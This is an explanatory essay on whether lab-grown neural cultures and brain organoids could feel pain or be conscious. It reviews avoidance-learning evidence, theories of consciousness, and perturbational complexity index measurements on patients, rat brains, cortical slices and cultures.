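The first premise is weaker than it looks. The random stimulation the cultures received did decrease as their rallies lengthened, but that could be a by-product. If the simpler explanation is right and the feedback only stabilises or disrupts connections, nothing in the culture is organised around avoiding anything. The free energy explanation supports the premise better, but it applies to every self-organising system, so it can't by itself identify which ones feel.

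Defenders of the second premise can make it true by definition by using "aversive" to mean only "what the system learns to avoid", but then very simple systems meet the condition.

In the 1990s the psychologist James Grau and his colleagues studied rats whose spinal cords they had cut, so that the lower cord had no connection to the brain. Rats that received a shock whenever a hind leg hung down learned to hold the leg up. Other rats received shocks at the same moments, wherever their own leg was, and did not learn. This kind of control, which DishBrain lacked, showed that the spinal cord's learning depended on the link between leg position and shock. People with a complete spinal injury can have withdrawal reflexes in a leg while reporting no feeling there.

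Even a single cell can do something similar. When particles irritate *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism with no neurons, it may first bend away, then reverse the beating of its tiny hairs, then contract, and finally detach and swim off. Herbert Jennings described this sequence in 1906, and a Harvard group reproduced much of it in 2019 using plastic beads. *Stentor* changes its response to a continuing irritant, although it is debatable whether this counts as learning.

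Software makes the point most clearly. Suppose a program chooses between actions A and B by keeping an estimate Q of each one's score and picking the higher. After every try it applies the rule

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the score just received and α is the step size, here 0.5. Both estimates start at 0, A always scores −1 and B always scores 0. After one try of A, its estimate falls to −0.5, and the program chooses B from then on. It has learned to avoid a penalty, and nobody thinks that the penalty hurt.

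The argument therefore depends entirely on the third premise, and these cases count against it to different degrees. The program is close to a counterexample. The spinal cord is less conclusive, because the patient's report comes from the brain, and a cord with feelings of its own couldn't report them. The rats show that avoidance learning doesn't require the brain circuits on which human pain depends, so avoidance learning in a dish is weak evidence that anything there performs the function of those circuits.

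Even if cultures did feel something, longer rallies would not show whether the signals were pleasant or unpleasant. Adding 1 to both scores and both starting estimates in the program leaves its choices exactly the same, although A now scores 0 and B scores +1, because its behaviour depends on the difference between the scores and not on where zero lies. Similarly, longer rallies would fit a culture that found the miss signal unpleasant, one that found the hit signal pleasant, and one that disliked both but disliked the miss signal more.

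Milford and colleagues give another argument that DishBrain's feedback could be unpleasant. They start from the free energy principle, because the experimenters themselves relied on it, and add the neuropsychologist Mark Solms's claim that a creature feels rising uncertainty as "unpleasure" and falling uncertainty as pleasure. If that holds for a culture, four seconds of unpredictable pulses would be unpleasant because they were designed to be unpredictable. The argument has some added force because Friston co-authored both the DishBrain paper and work with Solms on consciousness.

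But someone can accept the free energy principle and reject what Solms adds to it. Solms and Friston also deny that every predictive process is conscious, and Milford and colleagues themselves call consciousness in a network of a million neurons questionable. Solms describes unpleasure as movement away from a *homeostatic* settling point, such as a healthy body temperature, but a missed ball threatened nothing the culture needed to survive. Milford and colleagues count the feedback as information about an internal state, but it arrived through electrodes, just as the ball's position did, so it is hard to see what made it internal.

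Milford and colleagues then apply the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, it must have a model of itself so that it experiences the suffering as its own, it must be able to have its preferences frustrated in a way that feels bad, and it must be unable to step back from the feeling. On the second condition, they argue that self-models seem to have evolved to help organisms adapt to change, and since DishBrain adapts, a rudimentary self-model is worth considering. By that standard, one would also be worth considering in a rat's severed spinal cord, which also adapts. They conclude only that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering but is compatible with it. That is fair, though compatibility is an easy standard to meet.

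### Detecting damage and feeling pain

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, while pain is an unpleasant experience. The two usually occur together, but a surgeon's incision excites the damage-detecting neurons of an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing. The sensation of pain can also persist with little or none of its unpleasantness, or negative valence. Some patients on morphine say that they still notice the pain but that it no longer bothers them.

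*Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, published in *Nature* in 2025, makes the distinction relevant to cultured tissue. Kim and colleagues at Stanford grew four kinds of organoid from human stem cells and fused them in a row. The first contained sensory neurons of the type that carry signals from the skin, and the others modelled the back part of the spinal cord, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and the cortex. Together they form a simplified version of the route by which signals about pain and other sensations reach the brain.

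The team used a modified rabies virus, which spreads between connected neurons, to trace the links from the sensory neurons to the spinal neurons and then the thalamic neurons. When they applied chemicals that excite damage-detecting neurons, calcium imaging, which makes active cells light up, showed a coordinated response along the assembloid. They also altered the gene for Nav1.7, a sodium channel. People without a working version of this channel can't feel pain. Its loss in the assembloid disrupted the synchrony between the parts, and a variant that causes an extreme pain disorder made the activity excessively synchronised.

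That synchrony changes in the same direction as the suffering of people with the same mutations, but this is not evidence that the cultured tissue feels pain. Nav1.7 acts largely in the sensory neurons, at the start of the pain pathway, so a mutation there changes the signal before it reaches any tissue that could make it hurt.

The assembloid had no skin or body to protect, and no muscles to withdraw with. More importantly for valence, it lacked the wider network that neuroscientists associate with the unpleasantness of pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the amygdala. Generic cortical tissue doesn't supply these regions or the connections among them. The assembloid is good evidence that human nociception can occur in a dish. It also gives more reason for caution than the *Pong* experiment, because researchers who wanted to model the suffering of chronic pain, and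 not only its signals, might try to add the missing parts.

### What a measurement of valence would need

Most proposed measures of consciousness wouldn't help determine what is good or bad for cultured neural tissue, even if they worked on it. The perturbational complexity index, for example, measures how varied and widespread the brain's response to a pulse is. It isn't designed to distinguish agony from delight, since a person is conscious in both. Evidence of valence has to distinguish good experiences from bad ones, and ideally both from neutral ones.

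In animals, researchers can partly separate liking from wanting by watching facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still licked their lips at something sweet. A culture has no face, so experimenters would have to look for a substitute in its neural activity. One candidate is an activity pattern that appears after quite different stimuli that the culture learns to avoid, such as random pulses and a harmful chemical, but not after equally strong stimuli that it doesn't avoid. Experimenters could also test whether the culture makes consistent trade-offs, for instance between strong predictable pulses and weak random ones. A program could do that too, so the result would count for more if the pattern also matched activity that tracks reported unpleasantness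 in humans.

A third approach is to use drugs. If a painkiller stopped the culture from learning from the miss signal but didn't change its immediate response to the pulses, the drug might be acting on something like the badness of the signal. But it might just be blocking the synaptic changes that learning needs, so the experimenters would have to show that the culture could still learn in some other way.

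No published experiment appears to have tried any of this on a neural culture. The DishBrain team recorded firing and rally length, but neither measure has a neutral point. Kagan and colleagues call for measures of evaluative sophistication without proposing one, and Shepherd says that much work remains to link brain mechanisms to the richness of feeling. Animal researchers follow a principle of "refinement", which requires them to reduce suffering as far as possible. Kataoka and colleagues point out that this principle is hard to apply to organoids without a way to measure their welfare, though they note that Browning and Veit proposed some methods in 2023. Until such a method works, a laboratory that wanted to spare its cultures any suffering would not know whether to weaken the signal after a miss, strengthen the one after a hit, or leave both alone.

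## What theories of consciousness say about neurons on a chip

Nobody can yet measure whether a culture feels good or bad, but theories of consciousness address the more basic question of whether such tissue could have any experience at all. They specify what a brain must do or contain to have experiences. If one theory were generally accepted, ethicists could check a culture against its criteria, but none is. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, cite a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories, and they see the field moving further from agreement.

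Three systems show how the theories differ. The first is the game-playing culture from DishBrain. The second is an isolated organoid, which is purely cortical, receives no signals from outside and controls nothing. The third is a hypothetical looped assembloid. It joins organoids that model different brain regions, with sensory cells at one end and an output that changes what those cells receive.

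Laboratories have already made some of the parts for such an assembloid. *‘Consciousnessoids’* (Lavazza, 2021) describes organoids with primitive eye structures that respond to light, and an assembloid of cortex, spinal cord and muscle in which cortical neurons can make the muscle contract. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) reports largely unpublished work by Alysson Muotri's group, in which an organoid's activity moved a spider-shaped robot. When the robot came close to a wall, a computer sent pulses back to the organoid.

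### Six theories, three systems

| Theory | Condition for consciousness | Game-playing culture | Isolated organoid | Looped assembloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | The parts affect one another so that no cut leaves the whole unchanged | Yes, amount unknown | Yes, amount unknown | Yes, amount unknown |
| Global workspace | A network broadcasts information to many specialised processes | No | No | Only if a few regions are enough |
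| Recurrent processing | Feedback in sensory areas binds features together | Only if loops alone are enough | Only if loops alone are enough | Plausible |
| Higher-order | The system represents its own mental states | No | No | Only on undemanding versions |
| Midbrain | The midbrain combines bodily needs with a picture of the surroundings | No | No | Only with midbrain tissue and signals about a body |
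| Bodily regulation | The system regulates a living body it depends on | No | No | Only if the loop controls something the tissue needs |

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure. Its central quantity is Φ (phi), which in simplified form is

Φ(S) = min D(S, S_C), taken over all cuts C,

where S is the system, S_C is the same system after a cut has removed the influence of one part on another, and D measures how much the cut changes the system's effects on itself. Suppose neuron A drives neuron B and B drives A. Cutting either connection makes a difference, so Φ is above zero. If A drives B but nothing runs back, a cut from B to A removes nothing, and Φ is zero.

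The formula doesn't include sensory input or behaviour, so under the theory, isolated tissue can still be conscious. Hoppe, Habib and colleagues (2023) also explain this in *Human brain organoid code of conduct*. Neurons in a culture or an organoid form many loops, so if the theory is true, at least some of the tissue in each of the three systems is conscious. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion about current organoids in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, except any that lack feedback loops.

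That verdict follows from integrated information theory with almost no added assumptions, but nobody can calculate the amount of integrated information, Φ, in such a culture. The calculation requires comparing the ways to divide the system into two groups, and N elements can be divided in 2^(N−1) − 1 ways. That is 511 for ten elements and about 10³⁰⁸ for the 1,024 channels DishBrain could record at once. The perturbational complexity index, which the theory inspired, is a practical substitute, but it does not calculate Φ.

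In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, information becomes conscious when a network broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as memory, speech and planning. Neuroscientists link the broadcast to "ignition", a sudden surge of activity across the front and back of the cortex. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) interpret the theory as predicting that a disconnected brain would be conscious only if it had such ignitions, in circuits that at least serve the same functions as the frontal and parietal ones.

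The synchronised bursts in a flat culture look a little like ignition because they are sudden and widespread. But the culture has no known specialised processes to receive a broadcast, and a burst that is much the same each time carries little information. A purely cortical organoid falls short for similar reasons. The assembloid does have distinct regions, but whether it qualifies depends on how many specialised processes a workspace needs, and the theory gives no minimum. If three are enough, a modest computer program with a shared memory might qualify too.

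Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory comes from research on vision. Signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and Lamme argues that a person sees something consciously only when signals also run back and bind features, such as a colour and an edge, into one object. All three systems easily qualify if feedback loops are enough, but if the loops must bind sensory features, the isolated organoid fails because it has none to bind. The game-playing culture receives two features, the place and the rate of the pulses, but nobody has shown that it combines them. An assembloid would be a better candidate if feedback from one region changed how another responded to light. Evidence from the visual cortex of adults can't show how much recurrence neurons in a dish would need to be conscious.

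Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Nothing suggests that a culture or an isolated organoid does this. Niikawa and colleagues point out that a developing brain seems to represent the world before it represents its own states. First-order theories require only a usable representation of the world, so an assembloid that had reached only the earlier stage could be conscious on a first-order theory but not on a higher-order one. Some higher-order theories require something like a thought about one's own state, but for others, a circuit that tracks how reliable another circuit's signals are might be enough. In DishBrain, software rather than a neural circuit tracked the culture's activity and corrected for imbalances.

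The neuroscientist Björn Merker pointed out that some children born with almost no cortex still smile, cry and respond to people around them. He argued in 2007 that consciousness depends on the midbrain, which combines the body's needs with a picture of the surroundings to choose an action. Cortical tissue alone does not meet this condition. Laboratories also grow midbrain organoids, but philosophers disagree about whether these could meet it. Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning have suggested that on Merker's theory a working midbrain organoid would raise a reasonable suspicion of consciousness. Croxford and Bayne reply that Merker requires the midbrain to integrate information about a body and a world, and an isolated organoid has neither. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), Birch also treats brainstem function as important and stresses that current organoids lack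 it.

A related group of theories, which Antonio Damasio, Mark Solms and Anil Seth have developed in different ways, ties feeling to the regulation of a living body. The DishBrain cells fail this condition because nothing they needed depended on how they played. The isolated organoid fails it too, as does an assembloid, even one with light-sensitive cells. If an engineer let the tissue's firing control the pump that delivers its nutrients, assessors would have to decide whether a pump and a dish amount to a body. A looser reading that counted each cell's regulation of its own chemistry would include all three systems, but it would also include a kidney organoid.

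All of these verdicts depend on the assumption that theories developed for the human brain also apply to other neural tissue. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, warn that a theory could be right about the human brain and still not apply directly to organoids. One of the theories they consider, the temporal circuit hypothesis, requires the brain to alternate between a network for inward attention and one for outward attention. An organoid has neither network, but other tissue might perform the same function. Whether consciousness requires those particular networks or only their function is a philosophical question. Brain scans of healthy adults don't settle it, because the networks and their function always occur together in those adults.

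### Where the subject would begin and end

The verdicts so far concern the tissue. But if a biological computing system had experiences, their subject could be the tissue alone, the tissue together with its chip and software, or the whole loop, including the simulated world.

According to integrated information theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Its proponents argue that ordinary digital processors have very little Φ, whatever program they run. Since only a handful of electrodes connect the processor to the tissue, any conscious system would most likely be the tissue or some part of it. The three organoids whose responses the Braille classifier combined didn't affect one another, so the theory would treat them as at least three separate candidates.

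Workspace and higher-order theories usually define consciousness by what a system does, so silicon can be part of a conscious subject. If a program stored a signal from one organoid and broadcast it to five others, the program would be part of the workspace. Replacing the program could then create or end a conscious subject without any change to the cells.

Enactive theories hold that experience is an activity a body carries out with its surroundings. Croxford and Bayne quote Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, who compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. The isolated stomach might go through the same internal states, but it would not be digesting. This suggests that any experience would belong to the whole loop of neurons, chip and simulated game, though it's unclear whether a simulated ball counts as surroundings. Niikawa and colleagues say they don't know what the enactive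 theory implies even for organoids with bodies that could move around a tank. Other philosophers claim only that experience *can* extend beyond the brain, and Croxford and Bayne observe that this weaker claim doesn't rule out experience in an isolated organoid.

Bayne and colleagues distinguish the causes of consciousness from its components. Lightning can cause a forest fire without being part of it, and a cigarette could have started the same fire. They ask whether signals from deeper brain structures only cause consciousness, as lightning causes a fire, or are part of it. The same question applies to the software. If researchers replayed the stimulation from one game to the same culture, and it happened to fire exactly as before, the tissue would go through the same states, but its activity would no longer affect the ball. Any experience should be the same both times if the software is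 only a cause, but it could vanish during the replay if the loop between software and tissue is a component. Recordings from the tissue could not distinguish these possibilities, because they would be identical in both runs.

Whether the subject is the tissue or the loop affects what happens to it when a laboratory ends a session. Switching off *Pong* changes what the tissue receives but ends the loop, even if the laboratory feeds the cells overnight.

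An organoid may also have no conscious subject at all. Owen and colleagues note that researchers who look for the neural basis of consciousness in people can assume a subject exists, usually because the person reports experiences. Researchers studying an organoid have neural activity to examine but can't start from that assumption. Being living human tissue isn't enough to justify it, since kidney organoids are also living human tissue and nobody looks for a subject in them.

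### Islands of awareness

The isolated organoid is the hardest case, since it can't show anything through behaviour. Bayne and colleagues call a conscious system an "island of awareness" if sensory input doesn't shape its experiences and it can't express them through movement. They begin with people who come close to this. Patients under the anaesthetic ketamine can be unresponsive and cut off from their surroundings while having vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. Some patients completely paralysed by severe Guillain–Barré syndrome later recalled being vividly conscious. These people could eventually report their experiences, which a true island never could.

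The paper then considers three possible islands. The first comes from an experiment in which researchers connected pigs' brains to an artificial circulation system up to four hours after death and restored some cellular functions. They found no brain-wide activity, but the solution they used contained a substance that suppresses neural firing. The second is a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy but left in the skull with its blood supply. The third is the organoid.

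In experiments on slabs of cortex isolated from the rest of the brain, a slab of 10 by 6 millimetres was mostly silent, with a burst of activity every 10 to 30 seconds or so. A slab of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a slow rhythm of about one cycle per second, like that of dreamless sleep. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the slabs may lack the activating input that usually comes from deeper brain structures, and that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace it. Electrode arrays provide electrical stimulation, but nobody has shown that this restores anything like waking activity.

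Organoids are smaller than either slab, but some are more active than this comparison suggests. Lavazza describes ten-month-old cortical organoids whose regular oscillations resembled the brain activity of premature babies. A model trained on the babies' recordings could predict the organoids' age. He adds that the similarity doesn't show that an organoid has the same experiences as a baby.

Bayne and colleagues leave open whether organoids could be conscious. An organoid has never interacted with the world, which counts against consciousness if consciousness requires a history of interaction, but it also hasn't suffered the damage that a disconnected hemisphere has. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), a letter in reply, objected to their plan to look for islands of awareness by measuring the complexity of brain activity, and questioned whether they were still talking about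 subjective experience. The objection is fair, but it applies to any physical measure of consciousness, including those doctors use with unresponsive patients.

### The case against organoid consciousness

Four years later, one of the three, Tim Bayne, argued with James Croxford that isolated organoids aren't plausible candidates after all. Instead of choosing a theory, Croxford and Bayne look for constraints that most theories should accept. Their argument from embodiment runs as follows:

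1. Only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a genuine chance of supporting consciousness.
2. Isolated organoids have no such history.
3. Isolated organoids therefore have no genuine chance of being conscious.

The second premise is true by definition, so the dispute is about the first. Croxford and Bayne point out that every brain we know to be conscious has had a body. Dreamers are no exception, since their brains had years of interaction with the world before they fell asleep. Brain development also depends on sensory input. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after age ten never gain normally sharp vision and struggle to perceive shapes, whereas adults who develop cataracts see normally as soon as surgeons remove them.

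The cataract evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Croxford and Bayne need. Patients treated late do see, though badly, which suggests that early input improves visual experience but isn't necessary for it. Croxford and Bayne could answer that the rest of the patient's brain had a normal history. The fact that all known conscious brains had bodies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Until recently all functioning brains had bodies, conscious or not, so nobody could have found a counterexample. Croxford and Bayne accept that a brain without this history might conceivably be conscious, but they put the burden of proof on those who take the possibility seriously.

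Defenders of that possibility can point to how far organoids develop without input. Lavazza cites work in which gene activity in cortical tissue resembled that in the cortex of a fetus at 19 to 24 weeks, and he considers it an open question whether networks need inputs and outputs to mature. Croxford and Bayne respond that the pattern organoids share with premature babies may be a general precondition for later development and not a sign of consciousness, and that it appeared in very simple tissue. Both replies seem right, and they weaken the evidence for consciousness in organoids, but they don't support the claim that a body is necessary.

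Their second argument concerns representation:

1. Only systems that represent things are candidates for consciousness.
2. A physical pattern represents something only if a system uses it as a representation, or is ready to.
3. Isolated organoids almost certainly don't use their activity in this way.
4. Isolated organoids are therefore almost certainly not candidates.

Seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach isn't a word unless someone or something treats it as one. Croxford and Bayne use the second premise to answer the suggestion that an organoid could inherit maps of the body from the human brain it resembles. They argue that a 3D-printed copy of those maps would have the same structure but represent nothing.

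Critics are most likely to reject the first premise. It fits workspace, recurrent and higher-order theories, as well as Merker's, but not integrated information theory, panpsychism or some forms of dualism. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge this but say that anyone who wants to protect organoids on the basis of such theories should also protect thermostats and quarks. But a supporter of integrated information theory can hold that Φ comes in degrees and that a thermostat has far less of it than an organoid. Someone unsure about all the theories can also give weight to the fact that an organoid, unlike a thermostat, consists of human neurons. Niikawa and colleagues note that biological naturalists may count an organoid's human genes and brain-like development in its favour.

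The review *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that it is premature to dismiss this possibility because organoids are structurally simple and lack bodies, or because of scientific consensus. Part of this disagreement is about how much evidence is needed before taking precautions. Croxford and Bayne would take precautions only if consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly share. Niikawa and colleagues think disagreement among theories can be enough if ignoring the possibility might harm the organoid.

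The most important part of the paper for biological computing is its exemption. Croxford and Bayne restrict their conclusion to isolated organoids and say there may be a strong case for precaution with "cyborg assembloids", which connect organoids to robots or computers. Such systems need not violate either constraint. The exemption clearly covers the looped assembloid, and at least its reasoning applies to the *Pong* culture.

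It is less clear whether the *Pong* culture *satisfies* the constraints. Its cells grew for weeks without meaningful input and then played in twenty-minute sessions, and Croxford and Bayne don't say how much interaction counts as a history. The software used the culture's spikes to move the paddle, so the spikes did have a user. But if representations must have a user inside the tissue, researchers would need evidence that some neurons used the activity of others as information about the ball, which rally length doesn't provide.

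### Using theories that disagree

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2019) propose that existing rules for stem cell research are enough until organoids become conscious, and that stricter limits should apply after that. Anyone enforcing this has to decide where consciousness begins. Theories of consciousness disagree about that, so which experiments are restricted could depend on which theory is used.

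Ethicists can still use the theories to compare designs. An isolated organoid would meet more of the six conditions if it were connected to other regions, to sensors and to something it must regulate to survive, and it would probably still meet any it had met before. A committee can therefore treat the looped assembloid as the more serious case without knowing which theory is true. It can't rank the *Pong* culture against the isolated organoid this way, because the culture is the better candidate under Croxford and Bayne's constraints, while the organoid might be the better candidate under integrated information theory if its three-dimensional wiring is more integrated.

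Neuroscientists can also use the theories to decide what to find out before a committee meets, such as whether one region's feedback changes another's response. The theories are less useful for assessing welfare, because only the midbrain and bodily regulation theories connect consciousness closely with needs or feelings. *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* goes further and argues that what we can know about an organoid's consciousness isn't enough to determine which protections it should have.

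It is tempting to combine the theories into one number. If w is the weight someone gives to each theory and p is the probability of consciousness according to that theory, the average is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Suppose the probability that the isolated organoid is conscious is 1 under integrated information theory and 0 under every other theory. A committee member who gives integrated information theory a weight of 20% arrives at 20%, and a colleague who gives it 2% arrives at 2%. They disagree as much as before, but now about the weights. Equal weights don't help, because the result depends on how the theories are grouped. Weighting 22 theories equally gives about 4.5%, but sorting them into four equally weighted families, with integrated information as one of the four, gives 25%.

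The average can also combine answers to different questions. If one theory gives a probability that the tissue is conscious and another gives a probability that the whole loop is, their average isn't the probability that either is conscious. The theories also have different implications for precautions. Suppose a laboratory disconnects an assembloid from its sensors before it has built up any history of interaction. On Croxford and Bayne's view, this removes the main reason for concern, while on integrated information theory the tissue may be as conscious as before. A high probability from either theory could produce the same average, so the laboratory can't use the average to judge whether disconnecting the assembloid would help.

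## Measures of consciousness tested on cultured neurons

Researchers can test a measure of consciousness without first agreeing on a theory if they try it on people who can later say whether they were conscious. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) has done well in such tests, and doctors are interested in it because of its results with sleepers, anaesthetised volunteers and patients with brain injuries. Several laboratories have since adapted it to rats, slices of cortex and neural cultures. Other groups have looked in cultured tissue for neural criticality, which some studies link to waking consciousness, and for brain rhythms like those of premature babies.

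### How PCI turns a pulse into a number

In a patient, the procedure has five steps.

1. A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex, which makes neurons there fire. The researchers repeat the pulse every two seconds or so, often 100 to 200 times.
2. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response, an electroencephalogram (EEG). Software then estimates which patches of cortex produced the currents.
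3. A statistical test compares the activity of each patch after the pulse with its activity before. The software writes a 1 wherever the response stands out from the background and a 0 everywhere else. This produces a matrix of sites by time steps, covering about 300 milliseconds.
4. A compression algorithm, called Lempel–Ziv after its inventors, counts how many new pieces it needs to build up the matrix. A repetitive matrix needs few.
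5. The software adjusts this count for the size of the matrix and the share of ones in it.

The adjustment is

PCI = c·log₂(L) / (L·H),

where c is the number of pieces and L the number of entries in the matrix. H is the entropy of the entries, −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₀ log₂ p₀, where p₁ is the share of ones and p₀ the share of zeros. It equals 1 if half the entries are ones and approaches 0 if nearly all entries are the same. The formula compares c with the count one would expect from a long random sequence with the same share of ones. In a large matrix, a random pattern therefore scores close to 1 and a very simple one close to 0. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, set the index to zero whenever H was 0.08 or less, because so few ones could be false alarms.

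The statistical test matters as much as the compression, because random noise is very hard to compress and could produce a high score on its own. The test keeps only activity that the pulse reliably causes, which removes most noise because noise differs from one pulse to the next. A high PCI therefore requires a response that is both varied and repeatable. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) applied Lempel–Ziv compression to ongoing EEG without any pulse, which is easier but lacks this protection against noise.

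### A worked example

Suppose researchers record four sites over eight time steps, so L = 32. In a stereotyped response, all four sites switch on together and then fall silent together. In a varied response, activity travels across the sites twice. Each group of four digits below shows the four sites at one time step.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
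| Stereotyped | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| Varied | 1000 | 1100 | 0111 | 0110 | 0011 | 1100 | 0110 | 0011 |

Both responses contain 16 ones and 16 zeros, so H = 1 and the formula becomes PCI = 5c/32. The algorithm joins the groups into one string and reads it from left to right. It lengthens the current piece as long as that piece has occurred earlier in the string, and ends the piece as soon as it is new. The earlier occurrence may overlap the current piece, so a long run of ones counts as repetition. Any digits left over at the end count as one more piece.

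The stereotyped string splits into a single 1, fifteen ones followed by a zero, and the remaining fifteen zeros, which gives c = 3 and a PCI of 0.47. The varied string splits into 1, 0, 001, 1000111, 0110001111 and 0001100011, which gives c = 6 and a PCI of 0.94. Its last ten digits form a single piece because the same sequence occurs near the beginning of the string.

A score of 0.47 is very high for such a simple response. The correction for length works well only for long strings, and 32 entries are too few. In a matrix with 6,000 entries, the same response (everything on for the first half, everything off for the second) would still split into three pieces, but its PCI would be about 0.006.

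### What the values mean in people

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) gave the first ranges for patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show only reflexes, scored 0.19 to 0.31. Those in a minimally conscious state, who show purposeful behaviour inconsistently, scored 0.32 to 0.49. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but almost completely paralysed, scored 0.51 to 0.62.

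Bai, Xia and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* that the boundary between the vegetative and minimally conscious ranges came from only six patients in each group. Their own patient, a 47-year-old woman, met the behavioural criteria for a minimally conscious state, but her PCI of 0.28 was in the vegetative range. After 20 daily treatments with magnetic stimulation, she could follow simple commands and her PCI was 0.37.

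A larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), started with 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could report whether they had been conscious, and produced a single PCI cut-off of 0.31. According to Sinitsyn and colleagues, this cut-off perfectly separated the conscious conditions (including wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia) from the unconscious ones (dreamless sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon). PCI can therefore detect experience in people who are cut off from their surroundings and don't respond, which is why it interests organoid researchers.

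The cut-off came from the same people it separated so well, so it needed testing on new patients. Sinitsyn and colleagues did this in Moscow, with analysts who didn't know the patients' diagnoses. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31, a sensitivity of 92%, but so did four of the 11 patients who showed only reflexes. Those four may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Six months later, one of them had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the team had no information on the fourth. PCI is thus good at identifying patients whose behaviour shows some awareness, but nobody knows how often it wrongly indicates consciousness in patients whose behaviour shows none.

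### Rats and slices of cortex

The original index takes a lot of computation. The review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes PCI-ST, a quicker version that needs fewer electrodes and has a sensitivity of 91.9%. PCI-ST breaks the response into independent components and counts how often each one changes state. The score is the number of components multiplied by the average number of changes, so it can be far greater than 1.

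In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) measured PCI-ST in nine rats. They stimulated the motor cortex through implanted wires and recorded the response through small screws in the skull. The average score was 42.35 when the rats were awake and 6.63 under propofol. The response had between four and five components with about nine changes each in awake rats, but only one or two components with about four changes each under propofol. Rats can't report whether they are conscious, but propofol removes consciousness in people, and it simplified the response in a similar brain.

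A slice of cortex in a dish can produce electrical activity like that of waking or sleep, though it is neither awake nor asleep. For *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* (2021), Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from the visual cortex of ferrets and recorded them with 16 electrodes. Left alone, the slices switched between active and silent periods about once every two seconds, as the cortex does in deep sleep. The brain releases noradrenaline and acetylcholine when it is awake, so the team imitated wakefulness by adding noradrenaline and carbachol, a drug that acts like acetylcholine. They also cooled the slices slightly and lowered the calcium in the fluid.

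In 20 slices, the average PCI rose from 0.103 in the sleep-like state to 0.141 in the wake-like one. The two drugs alone had already raised it significantly, and the cooling and lower calcium raised it no further. PCI fell when the researchers then blocked fast inhibition between neurons with the drug gabazine. At the highest dose, it dropped below the sleep-like level as the slices moved towards epilepsy-like activity. Excitation without enough inhibition makes neurons respond together and in the same way each time, like the stereotyped response in the worked example. In the team's computer model of 2,500 neurons, PCI was 0.08 in the sleep-like state and 0.14 in the wake-like one.

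### The test on cortical cultures

A neural culture has largely random wiring and lacks the layers and connections that a slice keeps from the animal's cortex. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) tested whether a culture would still show the rise in complexity seen in slices and whole brains.

They took cortical neurons from rat embryos and grew them for five to seven weeks on arrays with 59 electrodes, as many as Cortical Labs' CL1 has. Left alone, these cultures fire in slow, synchronised bursts that look a little like deep sleep. In each of nine cultures, the team did the following:

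1. They recorded spontaneous activity for half an hour.
2. They chose the two electrodes that evoked the strongest responses and delivered 120 pulses through each, one every five seconds. This rate is too slow to cause lasting changes in the synapses.
3. They added carbachol and recorded for another hour without stimulation.
4. They repeated the pulses at the same two electrodes, with the drug still in the dish.

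With carbachol, the neurons fired about as often as before, but more of their spikes fell outside bursts, and the slow waves weakened. To measure the complexity of this spontaneous activity, the team repeatedly split the electrodes into two groups at random and calculated how much one group's activity revealed about the other's. This measure, which they call neural complexity, rose by about 130%.

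PCI rose by only 22%. With one culture excluded, the increase was 11% and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.067). When the researchers calculated PCI from slow voltage waves instead of spikes, it hardly changed, going from 0.207 to 0.214.

Carbachol therefore affected spontaneous and evoked complexity differently. Colombi and colleagues suggest that the drug made individual neurons more excitable and their firing less coordinated, which made activity more varied without making interactions more complex. In an awake brain, a pulse sets off a long sequence of waves that differ from place to place. In the cultures, the response to a pulse became smaller under the drug but kept roughly the same shape. The team's explanation is that random wiring lacks the strong sideways connections and feedback loops that produce such a sequence.

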